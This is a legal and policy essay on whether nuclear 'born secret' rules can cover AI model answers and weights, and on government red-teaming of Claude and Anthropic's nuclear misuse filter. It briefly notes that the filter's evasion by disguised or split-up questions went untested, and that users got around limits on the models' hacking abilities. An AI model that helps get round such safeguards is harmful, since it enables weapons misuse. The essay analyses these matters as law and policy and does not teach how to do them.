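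The rule's constitutionality probably depends on what the government has to prove about danger. The definition of Restricted Data does not require the information to be harmful, so it can cover a correct but useless calculation. The Act punishes a fairly narrow kind of speech if prosecutors must show that an author had real grounds to expect harm, but very little protects the author if a judge can infer those grounds from the subject alone. According to Quist, Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for a DOE contractor, remarked that the words "born classified" gave officials "unanswerable authority".

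A court today might well block publication of a detailed and truly unknown weapon design. It would find it much harder to uphold a rule that also makes harmless private work secret. Judges usually avoid constitutional questions they do not have to answer, so they would probably rule on the particular document without deciding whether the wider rule is constitutional.

No later court appears to have taken up the question. The Supreme Court's brief ruling in the case is now cited mainly on a point of procedure. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, cites it as a warning to ask promptly for a fast appeal.

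The government has also avoided another court test. Kenneth Ford, a physicist who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, submitted a history of the project to DOE, and reviewers asked him to make extensive changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015), they did not try to force the changes or block the book. Ford published it despite their objections, and after the *New York Times* reported the dispute it became Amazon's best-selling title in physics, nuclear physics and military technology.

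## Can an AI model's answers or weights be Restricted Data?

An AI model's answer can probably be Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act's definition does not depend on who or what produced the information. It is less clear whether weights can be. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a developer committed an offence through a model's answers or weights. No court appears to have ruled on these questions. The fullest argument that the Act applies to AI comes from Kylie Zhang, who studies AI and law at Princeton, and Peter Henderson, a Princeton professor trained in computer science and law.

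### Zhang and Henderson's argument

Zhang and Henderson argue that if an AI model's answer contained instructions for a nuclear bomb, the model "may well be communicating restricted data". They see a "high chance" of liability even if every source was public. Their starting point is the injunction against *The Progressive*, which Judge Warren granted although much of the article came from public sources. An AI model also builds its answers largely from published material. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's answers.

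Zhang and Henderson's view of weights depends on who can get information out of them. An open-weight model might itself be born secret if training had embedded nuclear information that the public could retrieve. The secrecy would begin when training encoded the information, and it might cover the whole model or only the weights that encode it. People can use a closed model only through the developer's service, so the developer can add a misuse filter (a program that blocks dangerous conversations). If the filter works, they think, perhaps only the model's outputs would be secret.

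Zhang and Henderson also argue that developers may already have the "reason to believe" in harm that the communication offence requires, because AI companies have publicly warned of this kind of danger. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it was "substantially closer" to seeing real risks from AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson think a prosecutor could use such warnings against the company that issued them.

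They compare AI models with John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. They expect more models to cross the Act's threshold as AI approaches the ability of a physics student. They also write that the government classified Phillips's work and made it illegal to distribute. That would be a useful precedent, but it is hard to confirm because officials in the 1970s could treat private work as secret without leaving a public record.

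### Is the answer within the definition?

An answer on one of the Act's nuclear subjects is Restricted Data unless officials have removed the information from that category. Officials long ago released much of what a model can repeat about these subjects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, DOE's Director of Classification can decide that new information in a declassified field should be secret, unless it is already widespread in the open literature.

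DOE warns in its rules that published material may still contain Restricted Data, and it requires a review of any document that uses such material. A model trained on much of the web has probably learned both declassified facts and correct guesses that DOE has never commented on. Neither the user nor the developer can tell them apart by reading the model's answers.

Zhang and Henderson rely on *The Progressive* for the idea that public facts can add up to a secret, but an appeals court lifted the injunction in that case, and DOE's current rules support the idea better. DOE can classify a document by "association" if two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, produce a classified statement. It can also classify by "compilation" if the selection, arrangement or completeness of many unclassified items adds enough value. Under both rules DOE "may" classify the document, so a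 person has to make the judgment. Probably not every revealing combination is automatically secret, then.

In 1979, James Goodale objected that a rule against new combinations of known facts could cover any idea in the field. His objection is stronger for AI, because a model may combine facts in a new way thousands of times an hour. The rule would be workable only if it were limited to answers that reveal something specific about weapons or materials that readers could not have found already.

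### Does a wrong design count?

AI models sometimes invent plausible technical details. Congress's definition of Restricted Data includes "all data concerning" weapon design and does not require the data to be correct, so read literally, it could cover a useless design. Part 1045 suggests otherwise, because it defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", and an invented detail is neither a fact nor knowledge. Before DOE classifies something new, it must also reasonably expect its release to pose an undue risk, which would be hard to expect of a design that does not work.

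Errors would not keep a mostly correct answer from being Restricted Data. Morland's article contained technical mistakes, and Warren still blocked its publication. A wrong answer can also reveal something true, for example by ruling out a dead end or identifying the correct problem to solve.

A wrong design could matter in a prosecution even if it is not Restricted Data, because the Act also punishes attempts. Someone who sends a foreign government a worthless design that he believes is real might still be guilty. A developer whose model produced the same text by accident would not have made such an attempt.

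### Can weights contain data that someone must infer?

A model's weights might contain Restricted Data even though they are a long list of numbers in which nobody can read a weapon design. An encrypted file or an undeveloped photograph also contains information that nobody can read directly. DOE's rules define classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. The communication offence in the U.S. Code covers information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. It also lists "model", but in 1954 Congress would have meant physical models.

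The harder issue is whether the model stores the information or can only derive it. Suppose a secret report leaked onto the web and ended up in a developer's training data, and the finished model can reproduce it. The weights then work much like a compressed copy of the report, and it would be odd to treat them differently from a scanned copy.

If a model was trained only on ordinary physics but can work out a weapon principle when asked the right series of questions, it is more like a physics graduate who could design a bomb but has not tried. The graduate does not possess Restricted Data just because she could produce it. The same argument suggests that the information is created when the model produces the answer, and that the weights were never secret.

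Most real cases would probably fall between these two. A court could look at how much the user had to supply, since a model has not revealed the key idea if the user had to include it in the question. It could also look at whether the model gives the same answer to many differently worded questions, which would suggest that training had stored the information in the weights.

The result of Zhang and Henderson's test, whether the public can retrieve the information, can change after a model is released. People keep finding better ways to question models, and they can train an open-weight model further. Information that nobody could extract in January might be easy to extract from the same file in June. Because the born-secret rule assumes that information has its status from the moment of creation, a developer could find out only later that it had published a secret.

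The suggestion that only some of the weights might be secret would be hard to apply. Training spreads what a model learns across many weights that also serve other purposes, and researchers cannot reliably isolate the ones that hold a particular fact. DOE would therefore probably have to treat the whole file as secret or none of it.

### Open and closed models

Zhang and Henderson's distinction between open and closed models is sensible as policy but fits the statute poorly. The definition of Restricted Data has no exception for information that its owner keeps inaccessible. A weapon blueprint in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. Closed weights that contain the same information as open weights should have the same status, because a misuse filter changes what users can get from the service but doesn't change the weights.

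On this reading, open and closed models differ in what their developers communicate. A developer that publishes its weights sends them to everyone, while one that keeps them private sends users only answers, although it also shares the weights with engineers and perhaps with the company whose computers it rents. If the weights were Restricted Data, each of those transfers could be a communication to a person with no right to have them. That result could make it risky to run an AI company at all, and a court might adopt Zhang and Henderson's reading just to avoid it.

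Their practical point about open models is stronger. Once anyone can download the weights, they write, the developer "can't take it back". In June 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it could not provide two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign persons. He reportedly acted because users could get around the limits on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic then withdrew the models from all users, which it could not have done if they had already downloaded the weights. The law firm Paul Weiss similarly warned in July that action after release will not always succeed with open-source models.

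The Commerce Department used export controls in that episode. Its concern was hacking, so the Atomic Energy Act would not have helped. For a nuclear secret, though, the Act might work better than export controls. Massey (2025) points out in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that people can use open-source software without any transaction, so investment rules that depend on a transaction don't cover it. The Atomic Energy Act's communication offence does not require a sale, a contract or a foreign customer, so its wording would cover a company that gave away weights containing Restricted Data just as it would cover one that sold them.

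### Who communicates the data?

Only a person or an organisation can commit the offence, though Zhang and Henderson sometimes write as if the model could be liable. DOE's rules define "person" to include individuals, companies, institutions and governments, and an AI model is none of these. If someone has broken the law, it must be the developer, the user or another company that runs the model.

The developer of a closed model is the most obvious candidate for having communicated an answer, since its computers send the answer to the user. Warren read "communicates, transmits, or discloses" to include publishing in a magazine, and sending text to a customer seems at least as close to the ordinary meaning. But an editor reads an article before printing it, while a developer's staff will never see most of its model's answers, so it is hard to say that anyone at the company chose to disclose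 a particular one.

A user who only reads the answer has received Restricted Data, which is not a crime if he was merely curious. If he sends the answer to a friend or posts it online, he communicates the data himself, and the lower "reason to believe" standard applies.

When someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, the answer comes from their own machine, so there may be no communication when it appears. The developer communicated only the weights, perhaps months earlier, so its liability depends on whether the weights already contained the secret. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers do send the answers, but they did not train the model and may know little about what it can do.

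### What must a developer have believed?

The Act requires reason to believe that "such data will be utilized" to do harm, and "such data" refers to particular information. Anthropic's 2024 statement was a general forecast about future models, and it covered biological weapons and hacking as well as nuclear weapons. It would be weak evidence that the company expected harm from a specific answer no employee had read.

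The wording "will be utilized" also requires more than a warning that something might happen. However, Warren granted the injunction mostly because he found that the article could help other countries. If courts followed him, a prosecutor would need to show little more than that the information was dangerous and that the developer knew such information could be dangerous.

The standard is harder to apply to a developer with hundreds of millions of users than to a magazine editor, who can consider who reads the magazine. The developer can be nearly certain that some users want to help a foreign government, even with no reason to suspect any particular user. The statute does not specify whether that general certainty is enough. If it were, almost any developer whose model gave out Restricted Data would meet the test, which seems too broad for an offence with a ten-year sentence.

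Treating public warnings as proof of guilt would also reward silence, because a company that never discussed nuclear risk would be legally safer than one that studied it and reported honestly. More convincing evidence would include internal tests showing that a model gave reliable weapon advice, or a message from DOE like the one its general counsel gave *The Progressive*'s editors. A developer that released a model without a filter after a DOE warning would be in serious legal trouble. One that had installed a reasonable filter could say that it expected the filter to stop the answer.

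Some developers face a lower standard under a separate disclosure offence in the U.S. Code, which Zhang and Henderson do not discuss. Past and present contractors of any federal agency, and their employees, commit this offence if they knowingly communicate Restricted Data to an unauthorised person with reason to believe that it is Restricted Data. The government need not prove that they expected harm.

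Read literally, this offence could cover an AI company that sells a chatbot to a government office that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. If the company had said publicly that its model might produce classified nuclear information, that statement would be much better evidence under this offence than under the general one. But it would still be hard to prove that a company "knowingly communicates" an answer its model generates automatically.

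All these problems are smaller if the government seeks an injunction instead of a conviction. It would not have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and it could warn the developer before going to court. An order blocking the release of a particular set of open weights is probably the most realistic use of the Act against an AI company.

### Is model output protected speech?

A developer facing such an order would invoke the First Amendment, as *The Progressive* did. The developer's claim to be a speaker would be weaker, because it does not choose the words of each answer and may not agree with them, whereas Morland chose his words to persuade readers that nuclear secrecy was harmful.

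Courts have only begun to address whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. At an early stage of the case, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights. The ruling did not involve secrecy and does not bind other courts.

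The users' rights may matter more than the company's, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. A court that accepted this argument would not have to decide whether a machine can speak. It would ask whether the government may keep the information from the user, and the answer would depend on how dangerous the information was and whether it was already public, as it did in the 1979 *Progressive* case.

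Weights are less like speech than answers are. Appeals courts have accepted that computer source code can be speech, partly because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. People do not read weights for their ideas, though researchers study and share them. The government would argue that restricting weights is like restricting a machine. That argument is difficult to make under the Atomic Energy Act, because the government would be restricting the weights for the information in them.

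Developers could also object that DOE's procedure denies them due process, or fair treatment by the government. Its rules give a private author no hearing before the Secretary signs a classification decision. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how American law would treat limits on dangerous AI, considers the Atomic Energy Act a precedent for classifying AI research and concludes that a system requiring official approval may raise due-process claims.

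### One user, three answers

Suppose a hobbyist with no clearance and no government job asks a commercial AI model why splitting a heavy atom releases energy, and the model gives a textbook explanation. DOE presumes that basic physics is open, and this explanation has been in print for decades, so the answer is not Restricted Data and nobody has broken any law.

He then gives the model several published accounts of a weapon component and asks it to resolve the contradictions between them. The model combines them in a way no earlier writer had. The answer concerns weapon design, so its subject falls within the definition, and DOE could classify it by association. If a government file already contains the same idea, DOE could treat the answer as a copy of an existing secret. If the idea is new, the rules call for the Secretary's or Deputy Secretary's signature. If the model has combined the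 accounts wrongly, there may be no secret.

Neither the hobbyist nor the developer can tell which of these is true. The developer's computers sent the hobbyist the answer, but no employee expected it, and the hobbyist did not intend to harm anyone, so probably neither is guilty. If DOE called the hobbyist the next morning and he posted the answer anyway, he would be in much the same position as *The Progressive*'s editors.

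Finally, he gives the problem to an AI agent, a model that can write and run programs on its own. The agent simulates many variations overnight and reports which one works best. Nobody has published the result, and perhaps no government scientist has found it. No insider helped either, so this is a stronger case for the born-secret rule than Morland's article. Design data under the Act includes theoretical analysis, so on the traditional reading the result is Restricted Data as soon as the simulation finishes. Zhang and Henderson single out agents like this as a reason for clearer rules, because it is uncertain when their synthesis of information "becomes 'born classified'".

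The developer's servers may now hold a nuclear secret in a log that no employee has opened. If the hobbyist had run an open-weight agent on his own computer, nobody would have communicated anything. A case against the developer would then require a court to find that the weights contained the result before anyone ran the simulation, which would be hard to argue because the calculation produced the information.

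### Why a developer cannot simply ask

A careful developer would want a list of information its model must not output. DOE's classification guides contain such lists, but outsiders cannot see them, and the published presumptions are too general to program into a filter.

Department of Energy (DOE) staff cannot fill the gap informally. The department's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) forbids people with access to classified information to do anything that would help an outsider find it, or that would confirm that it is classified or accurate. The department's list of current directives, *Statutes, Regulations, and Directives for Classification Program*, still included the policy in August 2026.

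The policy's details would prevent much of the help that an AI company might want:

- Staff may not mark a published document to show which parts are accurate or secret, so they could not openly grade answers that people had posted from a public model.
- Staff may collect publications on a subject such as centrifuges, but may not limit the collection to those that contain classified information. A list of web pages to remove from a model's training data would be just that kind of collection.
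- Staff should avoid saying "no comment" selectively, because outsiders could learn something from which questions get that reply. The policy suggests a standard sentence for every question on a classified subject.

DOE has good reason for these rules. If a developer could submit a thousand designs and learn which ones worried the government, it could use the responses to work out what is secret, and so could anyone who stole its records.

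A developer has one official route, which is to have DOE review a document before release, and the policy lets officials tell the submitter what the review found. This might suit a scientist with one paper, but a model can produce an unlimited number of answers, and a decision on one gives little guidance on a slightly different one. DOE might also refuse to explain its decision to someone without a clearance.

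Even sending the answer to DOE requires care. Under DOE's rules for health-research grants in the Code of Federal Regulations, recipients who think they have produced classified information may give it only to the Director of Classification, not to the DOE officials they usually deal with. These rules don't apply to an AI company, which has no such grant, but it would be wise to do the same.

Testing creates a legal problem for the developer. To find out whether a model can produce Restricted Data, the developer has to try to make it do so. If the test succeeds, the developer has created Restricted Data and has reason to believe that the model is dangerous. If it does not test, it might unknowingly publish a secret. Nothing in the statute protects a developer that tests in good faith, although a law that favoured ignorance would be perverse.

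Large companies have been able to make private arrangements with the government. Anthropic began working with the NNSA on tests of Claude in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Zhang and Henderson doubt that such arrangements can serve smaller developers, and want the government to publish thresholds and explain how to test against them. That would help, but a threshold exact enough for a filter would reveal part of the classification guide. DOE could more safely publish a procedure covering whom to contact, how to send material securely and how long a review will take.

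Zhang and Henderson also question whether secrecy is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps focus on later steps rather than information. Phillips drew the same lesson from his own design in the 1970s, when he called for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

### Could the Act override state AI laws?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act might also invalidate state laws on nuclear risks from AI. Their example is SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons that their models helped create. Under field preemption, federal law can displace state law on an entire subject. Zhang and Henderson suggest that this may already have happened with nuclear information, because the Act has no savings clause,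 a provision that preserves other laws.

The Act does contain a savings clause for its secrecy offences. The U.S. Code's *Applicability of other laws* (2018) provides that the sections on communicating, receiving and disclosing Restricted Data "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". A May 2026 copy of the Code has the same wording. Zhang and Henderson's argument rests on these offences, so their claim is wrong as stated.

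A weaker version of the argument might survive. The clause does not mention state laws, and Congress may mainly have wanted to keep the Espionage Act available to prosecutors. It also does not cover the separate sections that give DOE control over Restricted Data and let the Attorney General seek injunctions. The federal government could argue that those sections leave no room for a state to decide which nuclear information is too dangerous to release.

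The Supreme Court's decisions on nuclear power suggest that such an argument would succeed only in part. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Court held that regulating radiation safety at nuclear plants was a federal matter, but it let California block new plants for economic reasons. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal law did not stop a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law over a worker's plutonium contamination. SB 1047 would have worked mainly by making companies pay for harm, so *Silkwood* would have given California a good defence.

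The state laws that have since passed are even less likely to conflict with the Atomic Energy Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert help with a nuclear weapon, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims. These laws regulate how a company manages and reports danger rather than which nuclear facts a model may reveal, so a company can obey both them and the Atomic Energy Act.

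If a model gave a user a real weapon design, the developer might have to report the incident to California, but sending the design to a state official without clearance could itself be an offence. SB 53 lets developers omit from their published documents whatever they must to protect national security or comply with federal law. It would be sensible for the developer to handle an incident report similarly, telling the state that the incident happened and sending the design only to DOE. A state that wrote its own list of forbidden nuclear answers, or made companies show such answers to state inspectors, would be much more likely to lose in court.

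Some people want a broader federal role. De La Bruyère (2025), a fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, praises the 1954 Act because it let private companies use nuclear technology under central federal oversight. Congress has considered overriding state AI laws directly. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) describes a moratorium on state AI regulation that the House passed in May 2025 and Congress later dropped from the budget bill. Republicans tried again that November with the annual defence bill. The Atomic Energy Act could not override state AI laws as broadly, because its secrecy rules cover only nuclear subjects. State laws on AI and biological or chemical weapons would remain in force even if Zhang and Henderson were right.

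## What becomes secret when the government tests an AI model's nuclear knowledge?

When government experts test an AI model's nuclear knowledge, their questions, their grades for the answers and their conclusions can all become secret. The developer keeps its model and whatever it builds from material the government has agreed to share. The best-documented example is Anthropic's work since April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme. That work led to a misuse filter for nuclear conversations in August 2025. Anthropic has published test scores for the filter, but not the NNSA's findings about its Claude models.

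### A Claude model in a Top Secret cloud

An AI company cannot tell whether its model's answer about a weapon is a real secret or a plausible invention. The NNSA's experts can, but they cannot type secrets into an ordinary website. Anthropic and the NNSA therefore put a copy of Claude inside a government computing environment approved for Top Secret information. Anthropic prepared the model through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business. It told Axios it believed no frontier model had been used in such an environment before.

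In a pilot due to run until February 2025, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find out whether people could use the models for harmful purposes such as developing weapons. They could ask anything because the questions and answers stayed inside the secure system. But Anthropic could not fix weaknesses it was not allowed to hear about, so the two sides also needed information that the NNSA could share with the company.

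### How Anthropic built the filter

After a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which help distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build its misuse filter, which it compares to the spam filter in an email inbox.

Testing the filter was awkward because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the filter's labels matched the expected ones. Anthropic then adjusted the filter and repeated the process.

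Anthropic published three figures from these tests:

- The filter detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, so it missed 5.2%.
- It raised no false alarms on the harmless prompts.
- Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

The first two are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the filter had mislabelled as harmful, and later corrected this.

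### What 96% accuracy does not show

The 96% figure depends on the mix of prompts. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. The filter missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all prompts, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. In a set of 300, about 220 would have been harmful and about 80 harmless, and the filter would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

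Harmful conversations make up a much smaller share of real use, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. The detection and false-alarm rates are therefore much more informative than overall accuracy.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 80. Across a million harmless nuclear conversations, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms.

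The filter did produce false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic also summarises groups of flagged conversations together, and this extra context allowed it to correctly identify these as harmless. The company wrote that the filter "still performed well" on real conversations, but published no rates for them.

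Anthropic's example of a successful detection also came from its own staff. Red teamers who did not know about the filter sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the filter flagged them. This is a fair check that the filter works outside the original test set, but Anthropic did not report testing it against someone who knows about the filter and disguises a question or splits it into innocent-looking parts.

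These figures measure how well the filter identifies worrying conversations, not what Claude knows. The filter could score 96% on conversations with a model that knew nothing about weapons.

### Which parts of the exercise are secret

Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published a list of what is classified, so the status of most items must be inferred from the general rules. Anything that reveals weapon design can be Restricted Data, whoever wrote it. The NNSA's own work is also government information, so officials can use ordinary classification for parts that fall outside the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data. They could not normally classify a test that a company ran by itself this way.

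The NNSA holds **the experts' prompts**. A question can reveal a secret even if nobody answers it, because an expert who asks about one exact measurement shows that it matters. Anthropic received some example prompts, so the NNSA must have considered at least those safe to share with the company, but Anthropic may still not be allowed to publish them.

Claude's answers stay in the secure system with the prompts. Whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data in its own right is disputed, but the NNSA has little need to settle the question while the answers remain in that system. Anthropic could not publish them without a government review.

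**The experts' judgments** are probably the most sensitive part of the test. If Claude suggests three ways to solve a design problem, all of them already discussed on public websites, and an expert marks the second as correct, the mark confirms which one works, even though the answer itself revealed nothing new. DOE's "no comment" policy forbids staff to confirm published guesses for the same reason. The NNSA would keep these judgments, and Anthropic could publish them only if officials declassified them.

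The NNSA knows its overall verdict on how much help Claude gave, but Anthropic knows only what the agency chose to share. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic said it received only high-level metrics and guidance from the agency and did not publish the results.

If the company announced only good results, people would infer a bad result from its silence about the next model, and would-be weapon makers would know which model to use. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, which suggests that some lessons about method were less sensitive than the results.

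The list of risk indicators, which both the NNSA and Anthropic hold, is probably unclassified but not for general release. Anthropic used it to build a filter for its commercial service and offered to help other companies do the same, which would be difficult with a classified document. However, Anthropic wrote that the NNSA had developed the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared with our team", which is also compatible with a classified list that only cleared employees could read. Anthropic has described the list's purpose but has not published it.

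Anthropic generated the artificial prompts and shared the results with the NNSA. Anthropic has published the prompts' scores but not the prompts. The NNSA's checks on the prompts reveal less than the experts' judgments do, because an official who agrees that a prompt is worrying confirms only that the subject is sensitive, not whether any answer to it is right.

**The filter** belongs to Anthropic, which decides how to use it. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Sharing the filter itself would carry some risk, because anyone with a copy could send it thousands of prompts and use the responses to reconstruct much of the list, though they could not recover more than the NNSA had already been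 willing to share.

Putting a copy of Claude's weights on a Top Secret system does not classify the original, just as taking a physics textbook into a weapons laboratory does not classify other copies of the book. But officials would have to check the copy on the secure system before releasing it. If the government trained that copy further on secret documents, its new weights could contain those secrets, and Anthropic probably could not get the weights back.

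A private warning from the NNSA that Claude was giving out usable weapon data would also be strong evidence that Anthropic had the "reason to believe" in harm that the communication offence requires. The company would then have to act on the warning without being able to tell customers why. Risk indicators are a practical compromise, because a developer can learn from them what to watch for without learning which answers are true.

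### What system cards disclose

The public gets less information about nuclear testing than about biological or cyber testing. In February 2026, the contents list of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a heading for conclusions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had long sections on chemical and biological risks and on hacking, but its contents list had no nuclear heading.

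The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, likewise rated the model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, using two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the safeguards on the more widely available model as covering cybersecurity and biology.

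This does not show that the NNSA has stopped testing Claude. The NNSA's results would not appear in a system card, and a card can cover nuclear questions under general tests of harmful requests. But outsiders cannot tell whether a missing heading means the risk is low, the tests are secret, or nobody ran any. Anthropic could remove most of that doubt, probably without revealing anything about weapons, by stating whether the NNSA had tested each model before release.

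In early 2025, OpenAI's system cards included results from tests of its models' radiological and nuclear knowledge. OpenAI could publish these results because the tests used only unclassified information, but it acknowledged that this limited what it could assess, since a full evaluation would need DOE's help. That April, it revised its safety framework and moved nuclear and radiological risk from its main list of tracked dangers to a list of subjects for further research. Google's framework from the same year put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single category, so a result for the category may reveal little about nuclear knowledge in particular.

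A developer therefore has to choose between a weaker test that it can publish and a stronger one that it mostly cannot.

### Can a model reveal secrets it never saw?

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". According to the institute, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to protect.

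Khlaaf's objection is most convincing for secrets that come from experiments. The government learned a great deal by exploding weapons and measuring the results, and a model would have difficulty deriving those measurements from textbooks.

This argument is less convincing for secrets that someone can infer. DOE's rules allow officials to classify a combination of unclassified facts, which suggests that people can derive secrets from public material. Howard Morland worked out much of the hydrogen bomb's design without access to secrets, although he needed hints from insiders.

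Models have also improved since Khlaaf made her objection in 2025. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that its newest models had solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. This is the company's own claim, and the problems did not concern nuclear weapons. But a model that can solve open problems in physics can do more than repeat what it has read.

Her premise that Claude never saw any secrets is also hard to check. Officials have released nuclear secrets by mistake, as they did at Los Alamos, and some of those secrets may have reached the web. Anthropic cannot search its training data for secrets because it does not know what they are.

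Even if Khlaaf is right about secrets, the filter might be useful. It is meant to flag people trying to develop a weapon, and Anthropic might want to know about them even if Claude could only repeat published facts. But she would have a good case that Anthropic and the NNSA had oversold the filter, because stopping someone from reading public information does much less for national security than protecting a secret.

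The NNSA could largely settle the argument by comparing Claude's answers with its own files. Its experts presumably did so during the tests, but the results are not public. The agency's decision to help with the filter is only weak evidence that they found something worrying, since a cautious agency would want a filter even if they had found nothing.

### Is the 2024 memorandum still in force?

President Biden gave this testing a formal basis on October 24, 2024, six months after it had started. His *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), also known as NSM-25, called on DOE and other agencies to test AI models for safety in classified settings. For nuclear risks, it directed the Secretary of Energy to work mainly through the NNSA and to develop the ability to test models quickly and systematically, including with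 Restricted Data.

It is unclear whether the memorandum still applies. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an unofficial copy of the text, shows that Biden issued it to carry out part of his 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025. That did not automatically cancel the memorandum, which is a separate document, but Trump soon told agencies to review their actions under the order. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's analysis from just after the election, left open whether he would rescind, replace or keep the memorandum. The Institute for Law & AI thought he could rescind it at once but noted that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations. Trump does not appear to have announced a decision.

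For Anthropic and the NNSA, the answer may matter little. They began working together without the memorandum and were still doing so in August 2025, seven months into Trump's term. A voluntary test needs only a willing company and an agency with the authority and money to run it. The memorandum mainly made the testing a duty for DOE, so without it a future Secretary could more easily let the work lapse.

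Trump has since set up a wider programme that developers can choose to join. Under an executive order he signed in 2026, the government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, an Associated Press report.

No other developer has publicly confirmed that the NNSA tests its models for nuclear knowledge the way it tested Claude. OpenAI comes closest, but its known arrangements are different. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

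In January 2025 OpenAI also agreed to give about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories access to its models, including one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used the models. The laboratories use the models as tools, which does not require testing what the models know about weapons.

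The list of companies in the new voluntary programme is not public either. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has a key role in the programme. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which developers were participating.

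## Can the government classify other findings about a privately built model?

The government can classify what its own experts learn about a private company's AI model, but not the model itself or what the company learns on its own. Congress never wrote a born-secret rule for chemical, biological or cyber knowledge, so only ordinary classification is available, and that covers only information the government owns, produces or controls. In practice, officials can keep more from the public than they can classify, because companies accept secrecy terms to work with the government and agencies can leave their findings unpublished.

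### Who produced the finding?

Suppose a company builds a model that may be able to break into computer networks without human help. If government evaluators test it and write a report, an official can classify the report because the government produced it and its subject qualifies. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify scientific matters that bear on national security, weaknesses in important systems, and information on weapons of mass destruction, so a report on the model's knowledge of nerve agents or viruses would also qualify. An official can classify the report even if it repeats the company's own test scores, but classifying the report doesn't classify the company's original records.

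A classified test is also government information, including its questions, pass mark and scores. In effect, so are the model's answers, since government staff obtained them by running the test. Like the NNSA's nuclear tests, such a test must be run on a copy of the model on a secure government system, unless the company has its own cleared staff and approved computers.

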